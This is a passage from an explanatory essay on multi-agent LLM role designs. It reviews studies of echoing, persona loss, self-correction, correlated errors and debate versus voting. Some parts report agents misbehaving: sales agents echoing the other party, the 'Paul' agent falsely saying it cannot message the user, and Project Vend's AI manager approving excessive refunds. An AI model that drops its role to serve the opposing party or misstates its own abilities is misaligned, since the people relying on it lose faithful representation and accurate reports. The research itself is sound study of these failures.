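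In the three kinds of buying and selling, the rate of echoing ranged from 5 to 70 percent across models. Gemini 2.5 Flash echoed most, in 64 to 73 percent of conversations for each kind of sale, while GPT-5 echoed in 2 to 10 percent. Reasoning models averaged 32.8 percent, compared with 37.7 percent for models without reasoning, and more reasoning effort made no difference. Telling the customer's agent that it was not responsible for the hotel's revenue reduced echoing in some models but not in Gemini 2.5 Flash. Echoing was much rarer in the medical consultations, perhaps because doctor and patient have clearly different positions.

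Echoing began at turn 7.6 on average. Because 93 percent of all conversations still ended in a completed transaction, a developer who counted only completed bookings would not have noticed the problem.

Structured responses helped more than better prompts. Shekkizhar and colleagues made each agent state its role in one field and write its message in another. Echoing then fell to 9 percent. But they tested this only on GPT and Claude Sonnet models, because the Gemini 2.5 models could not combine the format with tools. The worst model was therefore not in the second test, so the result doesn't show a fall from 70 percent to 9.

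Echoing is a serious risk when an engineer and a manager share one transcript. Their argument is a negotiation between opposed aims, like the sales in which echoing was common, and it could easily last eight turns. By then, much of the text the model reads before writing the engineer's next message is the manager's. If the engineer starts writing about how to reassure the customer, the team will seem to have integrated the two perspectives when only the manager's is left.

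Part of the problem may be that the model confuses its own messages with its partner's. *SPASM* (Luo and Laban, 2026) compared two ways of labeling the conversation history shown to a client agent and a responder agent. When messages were labeled "client" and "responder", human reviewers found echoing in 9 to 82 percent of conversations, depending on the pair of models, with the highest rate between two copies of GPT-4o mini. When each agent instead saw its own messages labeled "self" and the other's labeled "partner", the reviewers found no echoing.

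This fix is easy to apply, and a team of three could use it with one label for each partner. It loses some of the computation saved by keeping a single conversation, because relabeling changes the earlier text and the cached computation can't be reused. It may also be incomplete, since Shekkizhar and colleagues gave each agent its own version of the history and their agents still echoed.

### Where long conversations end up

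Conversations between models can also settle into habits that have little to do with the subject. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, call such a stable set of behaviors an *attractor*. They had two copies of each model debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, one in favor and one against. They turned each message into a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning and style, and subtracted the average for its topic. Each model's final messages formed their own cluster.

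Each cluster's distinctness score is its squared distance from the nearest other model's cluster, divided by its own spread. A score above 1 means a model's endings are closer to one another than to the other model's endings. Every model scored above 1, from 1.50 for Nemotron to 4.08 for Gemini Flash. The pattern was much the same when both copies were neutral discussants, so it came mainly from the model and not from the assigned sides.

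This suggests that an engineer and a manager who run on the same model will drift towards the same habits of conversation. It doesn't show that the two debaters came to agree, because the scores average over both sides. Ko and Geiping also recount an extreme case that Anthropic reported in 2025. When copies of Claude Opus 4 talked to each other, more than 90 percent of the conversations moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to symbols with hardly any words.

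Using different models for the two roles avoids a shared attractor, but one model may influence the other more. In mixed pairs, Claude Haiku pulled its partners towards its own style, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced. If the manager ran on Claude Haiku and the engineer on GPT-4.1 nano, the manager might prevail for reasons unrelated to the contract.

### The agent that stopped being Paul

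In February 2026, a personal agent called Paul, running on Claude Opus 4.5, stopped answering as Paul. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (Fraile Navarro, 2026) reconstructs what happened.

Paul ran continuously inside a *harness*, the program that gives a model instructions, history and tools. At regular intervals, the harness sent a "heartbeat" message telling Paul to check for anything that needed attention, and Paul replied with a fixed code if there was nothing. After a series of heartbeats, the user sent an ordinary greeting over the chat service Discord. The agent referred to Paul as someone else and claimed it couldn't message the user on Discord. The user replied, "I'm reading you on Discord, mate", and the agent went back to talking as Paul.

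Fraile Navarro first suspected that the repetitive heartbeats had pushed the persona out. But in 46 tests with the persona in place, including a word-for-word replay of the incident, nothing went wrong. The cause was in the harness, which included Paul's persona in the *system prompt* (the instructions that come before a conversation) when a session started but not when it resumed. From the second turn on, the model received shorter, general instructions and the full history of its conversation as Paul.

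This accident let Fraile Navarro test what happened when the instruction to be Paul was removed but the information about Paul remained. None of the 20 sessions failed when the harness restated the persona every turn, but 37 of 40 failed when it gave the persona only at the start. In the failed sessions, the agent replied to the user with the heartbeat code, did not recognize the channel it was using, or treated Paul as another person. All ten sessions with a single heartbeat failed, so more heartbeats could not raise the failure rate.

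Losing the persona from the system prompt did not always cause a failure. When the user had a personal conversation with Paul in place of the heartbeat, the model did not treat Paul as someone else in any of 20 sessions. Restoring the persona also worked in all ten sessions. The conversation history could keep the model in the role of Paul for a while, but one impersonal exchange was usually enough to end that.

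The user's correction was much less reliable than it had seemed in February. It brought back normal conversation in only 13 of the 37 failed sessions. In one of the others, the agent dismissed the correction as "Still a conversation between [the user] and Paul".

Even an agent that conversed normally could have lost its persona. Fraile Navarro asked agents that seemed to have recovered, "who am I talking to right now?" Only 1 of 18 still spoke as Paul, compared with 17 of 17 agents whose harness had restated the persona every turn. Most of the 18 answered simply as Claude. Fraile Navarro had revised the categories behind these figures after coders disagreed about answers that mentioned both names, but the original categories gave similar results (0 of 18 and 15 of 17). In another test, the user's greeting left out Paul's name. All ten agents replied without any visible problem but identified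 themselves as Claude when asked.

Fraile Navarro therefore distinguishes *represented* identity from *enacted* identity. An identity is represented if the context contains information about it, and enacted if the agent speaks as that identity when it says "I". This is close to the difference between describing a perspective and speaking from it. After the first turn, the history still contained information about Paul, but the agent often no longer spoke as him.

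The same fault could affect the engineer. If the software drops the engineer's role prompt on Thursday, the context will still contain the objections the engineer wrote on Wednesday. The model could summarize them correctly and write a fluent next message, but it would have no instruction to apply the engineer's standard to the manager's revised plan. A log that listed the message under "engineer" would be misleading about who was accountable for it.

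The study covers one model in one harness, and the final test was a question about the agent's name. An agent that calls itself Claude might still do Paul's work as well as before. A better test of a professional role would present the agent with a new risk after it has dropped the persona and check whether it still applies the role's standard.

### Training and reminders

A developer can restate a role on every turn or train the model to keep to it. Abdulhai and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Llama-3.1-8B in three roles: a student, a patient in therapy and a partner in casual conversation. Untrained models often failed in these roles by being too agreeable, for example when a model playing a depressed patient became cheerful after a few kind words. The training rewarded the model for each message that fitted its role description.

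Prompt-to-line consistency rose by 58.5 percent in casual conversation, 37.6 percent in therapy and 20.6 percent in teaching, and stayed high in conversations of up to 60 turns. Abdulhai and colleagues summarize this by saying that inconsistency fell by more than 55 percent. However, the reward and the main test used the same measure, so the model may have learned partly to satisfy the judge. A human evaluation supported the improvement but covered only ten dialogues.

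The researchers acknowledge that their method treats identity as fixed and may penalize a reasonable change of mind. A model trained this way to play an engineer might resist a manager's evidence as well as the manager's pressure.

Newer models still drift without such training. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B. Each model played a student with ADHD who tells a friend about the school day, in conversations of 28 turns. Every four turns, four judge models rated 18 symptoms, giving a total score between 0 and 54. With no intervention, the average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6. These averages combine all four models, so some may have drifted more than others. A real student might also show fewer symptoms as a conversation went on, and the study had no human conversations for comparison.

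The persona stayed in the system prompt the whole time. In the Paul experiments that was enough to keep the agent answering to the right name, but here it was not enough to keep the behavior. Leins and colleagues tried three kinds of extra message, each visible to the model for only one reply:

| Extra message | Reduction in the rate of drift |
|---|---|
| A short reminder to follow the persona | 22–27% |
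| The full persona description again | 35–38% |
| A new instruction about the particular behaviors that had changed | 87% |

For the last of these, a separate model compared the student's recent symptoms with the first ratings and wrote two to four sentences of correction. That model used the same ratings that the researchers used to measure success, which probably inflates the result, but the advantage over simple repetition is still large. Sending messages only when the ratings had changed worked no better overall than sending them on a fixed schedule, so the monitoring was useful mainly for deciding what to correct.

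The evidence on echoing is less discouraging for newer models. GPT-5 had low rates, but only in a single study of sales and consultations. For the Friday release, a separate monitor could detect that the engineer's last two messages didn't mention the unknown cause, and instruct the engineer to ask about it. The monitor would first have to check whether someone had found the cause.

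## Can a model criticize its own work from another role?

A model can stay in the critic's role for a whole conversation and still miss the faults that matter. If the same model wrote the plan for the Friday release, its reasoning as author may still be in the context and can make the plan look better supported than it is. Starting a new session removes that reasoning, but the critic still has the author's weights, including any errors learned in training.

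### The same error in two places

A model may fail to correct its own mistake because it lacks the knowledge to see it, or because it has the knowledge but doesn't use it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separates these explanations by putting the same error in two places. In one version, the user asks what 1 + 1 is and says the answer is 3. In the other, the user only asks the question, and Tsui writes the wrong answer into the model's own reply and lets the model continue. In Tsui's example, the model corrects the user's error but not the one in its own reply.

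Tsui calls the gap the *self-correction blind spot*:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message).

Accuracy here is the share of cases in which the model still reaches the right final answer. A model that recovers from 80 percent of the user's errors but only 20 percent of its own has a blind spot of 1 − 0.2/0.8, or 75 percent.

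Tsui tested 14 open models without reasoning training, on problems that ranged from trivial sums to long mathematical solutions. Their average blind spot was 64.5 percent. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3 percent. The word doesn't indicate where the error is, so the models must already have been able to find it.

The blind spot seems to come from the examples the models learned to imitate. In the collections developers commonly use to train assistants, the typical example answer contains no words such as "wait" or "however". In two large collections of reasoning traces, the typical trace contains 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. When Tsui trained a small Llama model on 5,306 such traces, its blind spot shrank by 76 percent, even though few of the traces were about mathematics.

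Reasoning models had little or no blind spot, and a few recovered from their own errors slightly more often than from the user's. Most of this advantage seems to come from their tendency to reconsider. After a planted error, DeepSeek-V3 reached the right answer 56.7 percent of the time. Adding "Wait" raised that to 90.2 percent, close to the 90.8 percent for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. A developer who uses a current reasoning model as a critic therefore has less reason to worry about this blind spot.

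Every problem in the test contained an error, so the results don't show how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a correct answer. Such mistakes may be why *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* found that spontaneous changes of direction generally didn't improve accuracy. Planted errors also seem easier to catch than real ones. When Tsui presented models with errors they had made and left uncorrected, this time in the user's message, they caught only 4.3 to 10.8 percent of them. They missed the rest whether the errors appeared to be their own or the user's.

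Tsui also found a direction in the activations of two models that reflects whose turn contains the error. Steering the models away from "my own turn" made them correct more of their own errors. This suggests that a program should pass the release plan to the critic as a user's message rather than leave it among the model's own replies. But the models in this experiment were continuing a reply they had already begun. A critic usually starts a new reply in response to a request for review, which may already have some of the same effect as "Wait".

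### Reviewing in a fresh session

In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) tested the more usual arrangement. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 documents in Korean (ten pieces of code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts) and then planted five errors in each. The same model reviewed each document three times under each of four conditions. In the table, precision is the share of reported errors that matched a planted error, recall is the share of planted errors the review found, and F1 combines the two.

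| Review by the same model | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New session, document only | 31.5 | 27.1 | 28.6 |
| Same session, one review | 26.2 | 28.3 | 27.1 |
| New session, document and original request | 27.4 | 21.8 | 23.8 |
| Same session, second review | 21.0 | 22.7 | 21.7 |

The fresh session clearly beat a second review in the same session, which mostly added false alarms. It did not clearly beat a single self-review, because the 1.5-point gap could easily be chance. If the author's conversation were the main obstacle, any new session should also help, but reviewers in a new session who had the original request scored below those who had the whole conversation. The results are imprecise because the sample was only 30 documents, but they give little support to the idea that clearing the context is enough to produce a good critic.

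Song first reported that the fresh session beat all three alternatives, but withdrew most of that claim after checking the records. In one of the three self-review runs, 92 percent of the reported faults appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files. Song could not confirm that the model had produced these faults, and excluded the run. With that run included, all three advantages would have been statistically significant. The remaining same-model records don't contain the model's raw output either, and Song describes them as unverified. The fresh sessions' F1 scores also varied a lot across the three runs (37.2, 25.0 and 23.7).

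However, the automated scoring may have rated some of the fresh-session reviews in the first run too low. The program matched reported faults to the planted errors partly by comparing keywords with descriptions in Korean, but 20 of those 30 reviews were in English.

### Bringing in another model

In a follow-up, *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) gave the same documents to models from other companies to review. In the main comparison, a fresh Claude session found 56 of the 150 planted errors and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 64. Both found 35 of the same errors, so together they found 85, or 56.7 percent. Two fresh Claude sessions together found 64, or 42.7 percent.

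That is a substantial gain for the same number of reviews, but this may be because GPT-5.4 is a better reviewer, not because it is a different model. On the 29 documents where the comparison was possible, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, scored no higher than Claude did when reviewing its own work in a fresh session. The headline figures also come from the first run, in which both kinds of pair did best. Across all runs, mixed pairs found 44.7 to 56.7 percent of the errors and Claude pairs found 30.0 to 42.7 percent.

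The models seemed to have different strengths. Given only the document, Claude scored higher than GPT-5.4 on code (an F1 of 40.7 compared with 29.8) but lower on tutorials (24.5 compared with 40.7). Song did not test these differences for significance. If they are real, the best critic for the booking software might be a poor choice for checking the letter to the customer.

Both reviewers missed the same 65 of the 150 errors. If their misses had been unrelated, they would have both missed about 54, or 36 percent (94/150 × 86/150). Some errors are harder to find than others, so an overlap above 54 is unsurprising. But the overlap means that adding a model from another company doesn't make the second review independent of the first.

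### Errors that models share

Different models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the errors of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average. Random choice among the wrong answers would give one third. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A firm that replaces both its author and its critic with better models may therefore get fewer errors, but the two may have a larger share of the remaining errors in common.

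The researchers also used some models to grade others. The graders overrated models less accurate than themselves, because a grader marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same answer.

The cost of sharing errors depends on how accurate the critic is. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models both accept the same false claim. If each accepts a share p of false claims, and their errors have correlation r, both accept

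p² + r · p(1 − p).

With p = 0.2 and r = 0.36, this is 0.04 + 0.36 × 0.16, or 9.8 percent. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers it to 8.2 percent. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but reducing each model's error rate to 0.15 lowers it more, to 6.8 percent.

Gorbett and colleagues measured those two correlations, one for pairs of models from the same family and the other for pairs from different families, using one method of reading claims from the activations of 15 open models. Pairing models from different families reduced shared acceptance of false claims only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent with that method, and increased it slightly with another. So a developer choosing a critic should probably care about its accuracy at least as much as about who made it.

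### How many votes three roles are worth

A formula from survey statistics turns correlation into something easier to picture. Suppose n roles each estimate the chance that the new version will lose a booking. Their errors average zero over many such questions, each error has variance σ² (its average squared size), and any two have correlation r. The error of the roles' average then has variance

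(1/n²) · [nσ² + n(n − 1)rσ²] = σ² · (1 + (n − 1)r) / n.

The first term in the square brackets comes from each role's own error, and the second from what each pair of roles shares. The average of m independent estimates would have an error variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the *effective number of votes*:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

Three roles count as three independent votes when r is 0 and as one when r is 1. With r = 0.6, they count as 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.6) = 3/2.2, or about 1.4 votes. If a single estimate is typically off by 10 percentage points, the average of the three is off by 8.6, compared with 5.8 for three independent estimates. Adding more roles hardly helps, because the effective number of votes, m, can never exceed 1/r, which is 1.67 here.

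Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine models from seven families that judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine models were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. The majority vote was right 72.0 percent of the time, about the same as the best single model at 71.8 percent. In simulation, a majority vote of judges with the same error rates but independent errors was right about 94 percent of the time. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time, compared with about 0.02 percent expected if their errors were independent.

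Kohli estimates that panels of ten people are worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes on such tasks. That comparison favors people somewhat, because the answer counted as correct was the one most of 100 human annotators chose. If the models all reasonably disagreed with the annotators in the same way, that would count as a correlated error.

Other work suggests that changing the prompt does less than changing the model. *SynthAVE* (2026) checked product labels with 21 judges, each pairing a model with a prompt. The judges' errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. Unlike Kohli's panel, this one beat every individual judge. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) instead had each model rate the same items ten times.

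In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) asked 15 open models for rough estimates of quantities that nobody can look up. They measured errors in powers of ten so that large and small quantities counted equally.

| Panel | Correlation of errors | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|
| 21 combinations of model and prompt (*SynthAVE*) | 0.36 | 2.6 |
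| 9 models from 7 families (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| 30 estimates from different models (Fortuna and Bertalanič) | 0.59 | 1.7 |
| 10 ratings from one model (*Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*) | 0.50–0.93 | 1.1–1.8 |
| 30 estimates from one model (Fortuna and Bertalanič) | 0.91 | 1.1 |

So 0.6 may be too low for the correlation between the errors of three roles on one model. At 0.91, the three roles would count as only 1.06 independent votes. But the 30 estimates all came from the same prompt, and an engineer's prompt and a critic's prompt might produce less similar errors. The models were also fairly small and ran without extended reasoning.

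In *Representational Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Committees*, Patel (2026) gave three copies of Qwen2.5-14B different role prompts and had each solve 100 school mathematics problems. The vectors representing their written reasoning had an average cosine similarity of 0.888, where 1 means identical in direction, and an effective rank of 2.17 out of a possible 3. The role prompts don't seem to have made the copies approach the problems very differently. This doesn't show that the copies made the same errors, since correct solutions to the same problem are bound to look alike.

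The formula also applies only to roles that judge the same material. If only the engineer has the test logs and only the critic has the test plan, each can contribute facts the other lacks, however similar their weights. A critic that runs on the same model as the engineer but has one more document may be more useful than a critic that runs on another company's model without it.

### Critics who don't mean it

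The human equivalent of a prompted critic is a devil's advocate, whom a group assigns to argue against its preferred option regardless of what that person believes. Spirituality & Health's *how to make the best decisions* (2018) describes an experiment in which the psychologist Charlan Nemeth compared devil's advocates with sincere critics. Participants decided how much compensation to award in a legal case, and each learned that two others also preferred a low award. In some groups, another member argued for a high award, either out of conviction or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate.

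The arguments were preprogrammed and identical, so any difference had to come from what participants believed about the person making them. Participants who faced a devil's advocate mostly came up with more support for their original view. Sincere dissent was better at getting participants to think in new directions.

In a 2001 follow-up, Nemeth and colleagues counted and rated the solutions that groups produced. They varied whether the group knew the devil's advocate's real opinion and whether that opinion matched the assigned one. Groups with a sincere dissenter did better than groups with any of the three kinds of devil's advocate, including one known to agree with the assigned position. Similarly, in an experiment with 201 employees and managers, groups whose members really disagreed were less prone than groups with a devil's advocate to look only for information that supported their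 favorite option.

An assigned critic can still be better than none. Roberto (2012) reports an experiment in which groups worked on a mystery, and those with a member assigned to question assumptions did much better than those without one. This is compatible with Nemeth's result, because Nemeth compared a devil's advocate with a sincere critic rather than with no critic.

A model with a critic's role prompt resembles the assigned devil's advocate. Anyone who reads "critic" above its message knows that it was told to object, and people on the team may discount the objection as a result. We can't tell from these experiments whether another instance of the model would also discount it. It is also unclear what sincere dissent would be for a model. The nearest equivalent may be an instance that recommends postponing after reading the logs, without having been told to object. A developer can leave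 room for such dissent by asking for a recommendation before assigning the critic's role.

### The crowd within one person

People can also usefully disagree with themselves. In 2008 Edward Vul and Harold Pashler asked people eight general knowledge questions and then, without warning, asked for a second, different guess at each. The average of a person's two guesses was generally more accurate than a single guess, an effect researchers call the *crowd within*. The benefit was larger when the second guess came three weeks later, presumably because people had partly forgotten the first.

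Averaging one person's guesses helps less than averaging the guesses of different people, as Fortuna and Bertalanič note. In data from guessing contests at a Dutch casino chain, the average of many guesses by one person was barely better than the average of two guesses by different people. The formula predicts this pattern when one person's errors are highly correlated.

Averaging repeated answers seems to help models even less than it helps people. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's experiment, averaging 30 answers from one model reduced its error by a median of 1.7 percent. If the errors had been independent and canceled out on each question, averaging would have reduced it by 74 to 79 percent. A new session completely removes the first answer from the model's context, while people don't completely forget theirs even after three weeks. The errors still remain similar, which suggests that they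 come mainly from the weights and the question, not from anchoring on an earlier answer.

Later research on people found that the second guess helps more if they first reconsider the question from a different premise, which is roughly what a role prompt instructs a model to do. Fortuna and Bertalanič tried something similar by giving each of five models a different method for breaking the problem down. The team's error fell by 4.6 percent, but the result was not significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons. More varied answers help little if they all vary around the same wrong number, and raising the temperature, which increases variety, changed the team's error by about 1 percent at most.

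### A manager with the shopkeeper's weaknesses

Anthropic tried the arrangement in a real business, a small shop in its offices described in *Project Vend* (2025). Claudius, an agent based on Claude, ran the shop and lost money in the first phase, partly by giving discounts to any employee who pressed for one. For the second phase, Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs added a chief executive called Seymour Cash, also based on Claude, to set targets and approve financial decisions.

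In one message, the new manager, Cash, prohibited any price with a margin below 50 percent. Discounts fell by about 80 percent, and Claudius gave away half as many items. But Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, which cost the shop more per sale than a discount would. The two agents sometimes spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence", much like the copies of Claude Opus 4 that ended up expressing gratitude to each other.

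In another case, an employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Claudius and Cash were both ready to go ahead until another employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Many human managers would have missed this obscure law too. But it quite possibly appeared in the model's training data, in which case both agents had the knowledge and didn't use it. An agent assigned specifically to check contracts against the law might have used it, even with the same weights.

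Anthropic concludes that Cash shared many of Claudius's blind spots because they ran on the same underlying model, and suspects that both were too lenient because they had been trained to be eager to help. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on one uncontrolled case. During the same period, Anthropic upgraded the model, the tools and the instructions, and employees gradually lost interest in pressing for deals. The shop started to make money, but Anthropic thinks this may have happened in spite of Cash.

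Two other changes seem to have helped more. Anthropic made Claudius check prices and delivery times with its research tools before quoting them to a customer. Anthropic also added Clothius, an agent that designed and sold custom merchandise, so Claudius could concentrate on food and drinks. Clothius was probably also a Claude model, but shared weaknesses mattered less because it did separate work instead of checking Claudius's. The equivalent of the price check for the Friday release would be a program that reruns the load test and blocks the release if a booking disappears, however lenient the critic is.

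## Do debating roles reach better decisions?

An automatic load test can block a release when a booking disappears, but deciding whether two failures in 50 runs justify disappointing a large customer takes judgment. Developers often handle such questions with *multi-agent debate*, in which several model instances answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own. If debate improves decisions, a company has a reason to pay for separate roles even when they all run on one model.

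### Answer, exchange, revise, vote

A debate about the Friday release could go like this:

1. Each role answers without seeing the other answers. The engineer and the critic write "postpone", and the manager writes "release on Friday".
2. A program copies each answer, with its reasons, to the other two roles.
3. Each role answers again. The manager has now read about the lost bookings and the engineer about the contract, and both switch to a release to a small group of users. The critic still wants to postpone.
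4. After a fixed number of rounds, the program counts the answers. The small release wins by two votes to one.

A vote straight after the first step would have postponed the release. The exchange produced an option that nobody had proposed, so no method of counting the first answers could have selected it.

Yilun Du and colleagues introduced this kind of debate in 2023 to make language models more factual and better at reasoning. In the same year, Zhenhailong Wang and colleagues moved the whole discussion into one model instance with Solo Performance Prompting, in which the model names personas that suit the task and writes all of their contributions. As in the teams that Xu and colleagues' simulator produces, the personas share a single conversation, so their first answers are not independent.

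Part of debate's early success came from a flawed way of extracting the models' answers. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) compared debate with a simple majority vote on school mathematics problems. When they extracted final answers from the models' text as Du and colleagues had, debate scored 75.3 percent and the vote 67.0 percent, but this method missed many correct answers. When each instance had to state its final answer in a fixed format, debate scored 88.7 percent and the vote 94.0 percent.

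### Why the exchange may leave accuracy unchanged

Choi and colleagues explain the strength of voting with a simple model of debate. Each instance gives every possible answer a weight, and picks an answer with a probability proportional to its weight. If a is the weight of the correct answer and A is the total, the instance is right with probability p = a/A. It then reads n answers, including its own, and adds one unit of weight for each. If c of them are correct,

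new p = (a + c) / (A + n).

On average, c equals n times the average p of the instances whose answers it reads. If that average is the same as the instance's own p, the expected result is

(pA + np) / (A + n) = p.

So on average, the instance is no more likely to be right after the round than before it. A sequence whose expected next value equals its present value is called a *martingale*.

Suppose postponing is the right decision, and three copies of a model each give postponing a weight of 3 and releasing a weight of 2. Each copy is then right with probability 0.6. If all three answer "postpone", that probability rises to 6/8, or 0.75. If all three answer "release", it falls to 3/8, or 0.375. Averaged over all possible outcomes, it stays at exactly 0.6. A majority vote on the first answers would be right 64.8 percent of the time. One round of debate would lower that to 64.2 percent, because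 the copies have influenced one another and are more likely to be wrong together.

Voting improves accuracy in this model because random variation cancels out. With enough independent answers, the vote almost always selects the answer each copy is most likely to give, even if that answer's probability is well below one half. If a shared error makes a wrong answer the most likely, more votes make the vote more likely to select it.

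### Five instances and seven sets of questions

Choi and colleagues had five instances of a model answer seven sets of questions, from arithmetic to professional medicine. The table gives average accuracy (%). In the debates it covers, each instance read all the others' answers.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One instance | 72.1 | 62.0 |
| Debate, two rounds | 73.8 | 69.3 |
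| Debate, five rounds | 70.5 | 67.6 |
| Vote without debate | 76.9 | 72.4 |

Voting scored higher than debate for both models, and extra rounds of debate lowered the scores. For Qwen, however, the whole lead comes from 100 arithmetic problems, on which voting scored 99 percent and two-round debate 76 percent. On the other six sets, the two methods scored nearly the same (73.2 and 73.4 percent). For Llama, voting still leads by about 2.5 points without the arithmetic problems.

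The average accuracy of the individual instances mostly changed little from round to round, as the martingale predicts. But Qwen's fell from 49.4 to 40.5 percent on formal logic over five rounds, so debate can lower accuracy.

Another test came closer to a professional team by giving each instance a different profession. On school mathematics, a team that included a mathematician, an economist and a lawyer scored at most 89.0 percent by debating and 93.7 percent by voting. On medical questions, a team that included a doctor and a psychologist scored slightly higher by debating (84.2 percent) than by voting (82.4 percent), a difference of five questions out of 272.

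### When the roles hold different evidence

The martingale result requires each instance's belief to match the average belief of the instances it reads. Identical copies that all read one another meet this condition, but an engineer with the test logs and a manager with the contract generally don't.

Suppose the engineer answers "postpone" with probability 0.9, and the manager and the critic with probability 0.5. The average is 0.63, so a round of debate should lower the engineer's probability and raise the other two. If all three hold their views equally firmly, meaning their weights have the same total, these changes cancel out. Choi and colleagues prove that the group's average belief is then still a martingale, which means that further debate is not expected to raise or lower it.

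The average can rise if the engineer, having read the logs, holds the correct view more firmly than the others hold theirs, because they then move further towards the engineer's view than the engineer moves towards theirs. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) proves a related result: debate moves beliefs towards the truth if instances weigh one another's answers by a confidence score that tends to be higher for correct answers.

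A more basic limitation is that the instances in this model count answers and ignore reasons. In a real exchange, the engineer would mention the lost bookings, and one such fact can rightly outweigh two votes. Another theory, by Hu and colleagues (2025), allows for more than counting. According to *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026), it treats debate as inference about an underlying concept and gives conditions under which debate beats the initial vote.

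Different evidence helps only if the roles bring it up, and longer discussions don't ensure that they do. In the evacuation problem and two similar tasks, Li and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 teams were most accurate with 15 rounds of discussion, choosing correctly 23.3 percent of the time. With 20 rounds, accuracy fell to 13.3 percent. Discussion also helped larger teams less, raising accuracy by 34.8 points in teams of three and 0.6 points in teams of seven, although the tasks differed by team size.

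### When debate beats a vote

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, show exactly where any gain over voting must come from. They divide questions into three groups by the instances' first answers. Let V be the share on which the majority is right, H the share on which only a minority is right, and N the share on which nobody is. Then

gain = H × (share of H that debate recovers) + N × (share of N that debate newly solves) − V × (share of V that debate spoils).

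If V is 70 percent, H is 20 percent and N is 10 percent, a debate that recovers 40 percent of H, solves 10 percent of N and spoils 5 percent of V gains 8 + 1 − 3.5, or 5.5 percentage points. If all the copies always gave the same answer, H would be zero, and debate could help only by finding an answer that none of them had started with.

In their experiments, Qwen2.5-3B gained almost nothing from debate, while the newer Qwen3-4B gained consistently. With a matched budget, Qwen3-4B averaged 74.8 percent with debate and 71.6 percent with a vote among 20 answers. Most of that 3.2-point lead comes from 60 questions on morality, on which debate scored 50 percent and voting scored 30 percent. Without those questions, the lead shrinks to 0.8 points.

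Zhao and colleagues also made more varied teams from one model. They added small random changes to its weights and chose the versions that tended to get different questions right, which improved overall accuracy. A developer with only one model can therefore get some of the variety of a mixed-model team, although the members no longer have identical weights.

### The same budget for one agent and a team

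A team usually makes more model calls than a single agent, so it may do better just because it does more computation. To control for this, Tran and Kiela (2026) gave teams and single agents the same limit on *thinking tokens*, the text a model writes while reasoning towards an answer, in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*. Each question required several facts. In the debates, two instances answered, criticized each other's answers and passed everything to a third, which gave the final answer. In the "parallel roles" design, two solvers, a fact extractor and a skeptic worked separately, and another instance combined their results.

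The table gives average accuracy (%) across four models and two sets of questions.

| Thinking tokens allowed | One agent | Debate | Parallel roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 37.0 | 36.3 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 38.8 | 38.1 |
| 2,000 | 42.1 | 40.3 | 39.8 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 42.0 | 42.3 |

On average, the teams led only when the token limit was too low for useful reasoning, and they scored about the same as single agents at the highest limit. There were some exceptions. For example, with Gemini 2.5 Pro and a limit of 5,000 tokens, debate scored 47.0 percent on the harder set and the single agent 41.9 percent. The single agents also typically used fewer of the allowed tokens than the teams did.

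Tran and Kiela explain the general result with the data processing inequality, a theorem from information theory. If the roles' messages are all based on one context, they can't contain more information about the right answer than that context does. So an ideal reader of the logs, contract and test plan would do at least as well as an ideal reader of three opinions about them.

Real models use their context imperfectly. When the researchers replaced 70 percent of the tokens in the context with random ones, a team that worked through the question in steps beat the single agent. Adding irrelevant sentences did not put the team ahead. Messy documents might therefore justify using a team, but length alone doesn't necessarily.

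The value of a team also depends on the kind of work. The Google-led study *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four team designs on tasks that require tools and repeated action. It covers 260 combinations of model, design and benchmark, 180 of them on the first four benchmarks in the table. Scores are average success rates (%).

| Type of task | One agent | Debating team | Best of four team designs |
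|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9 | 60.9 | 63.1 |
| Web research | 31.8 | 34.7 | 34.7 |
| Office tasks | 62.9 | 66.4 | 66.4 |
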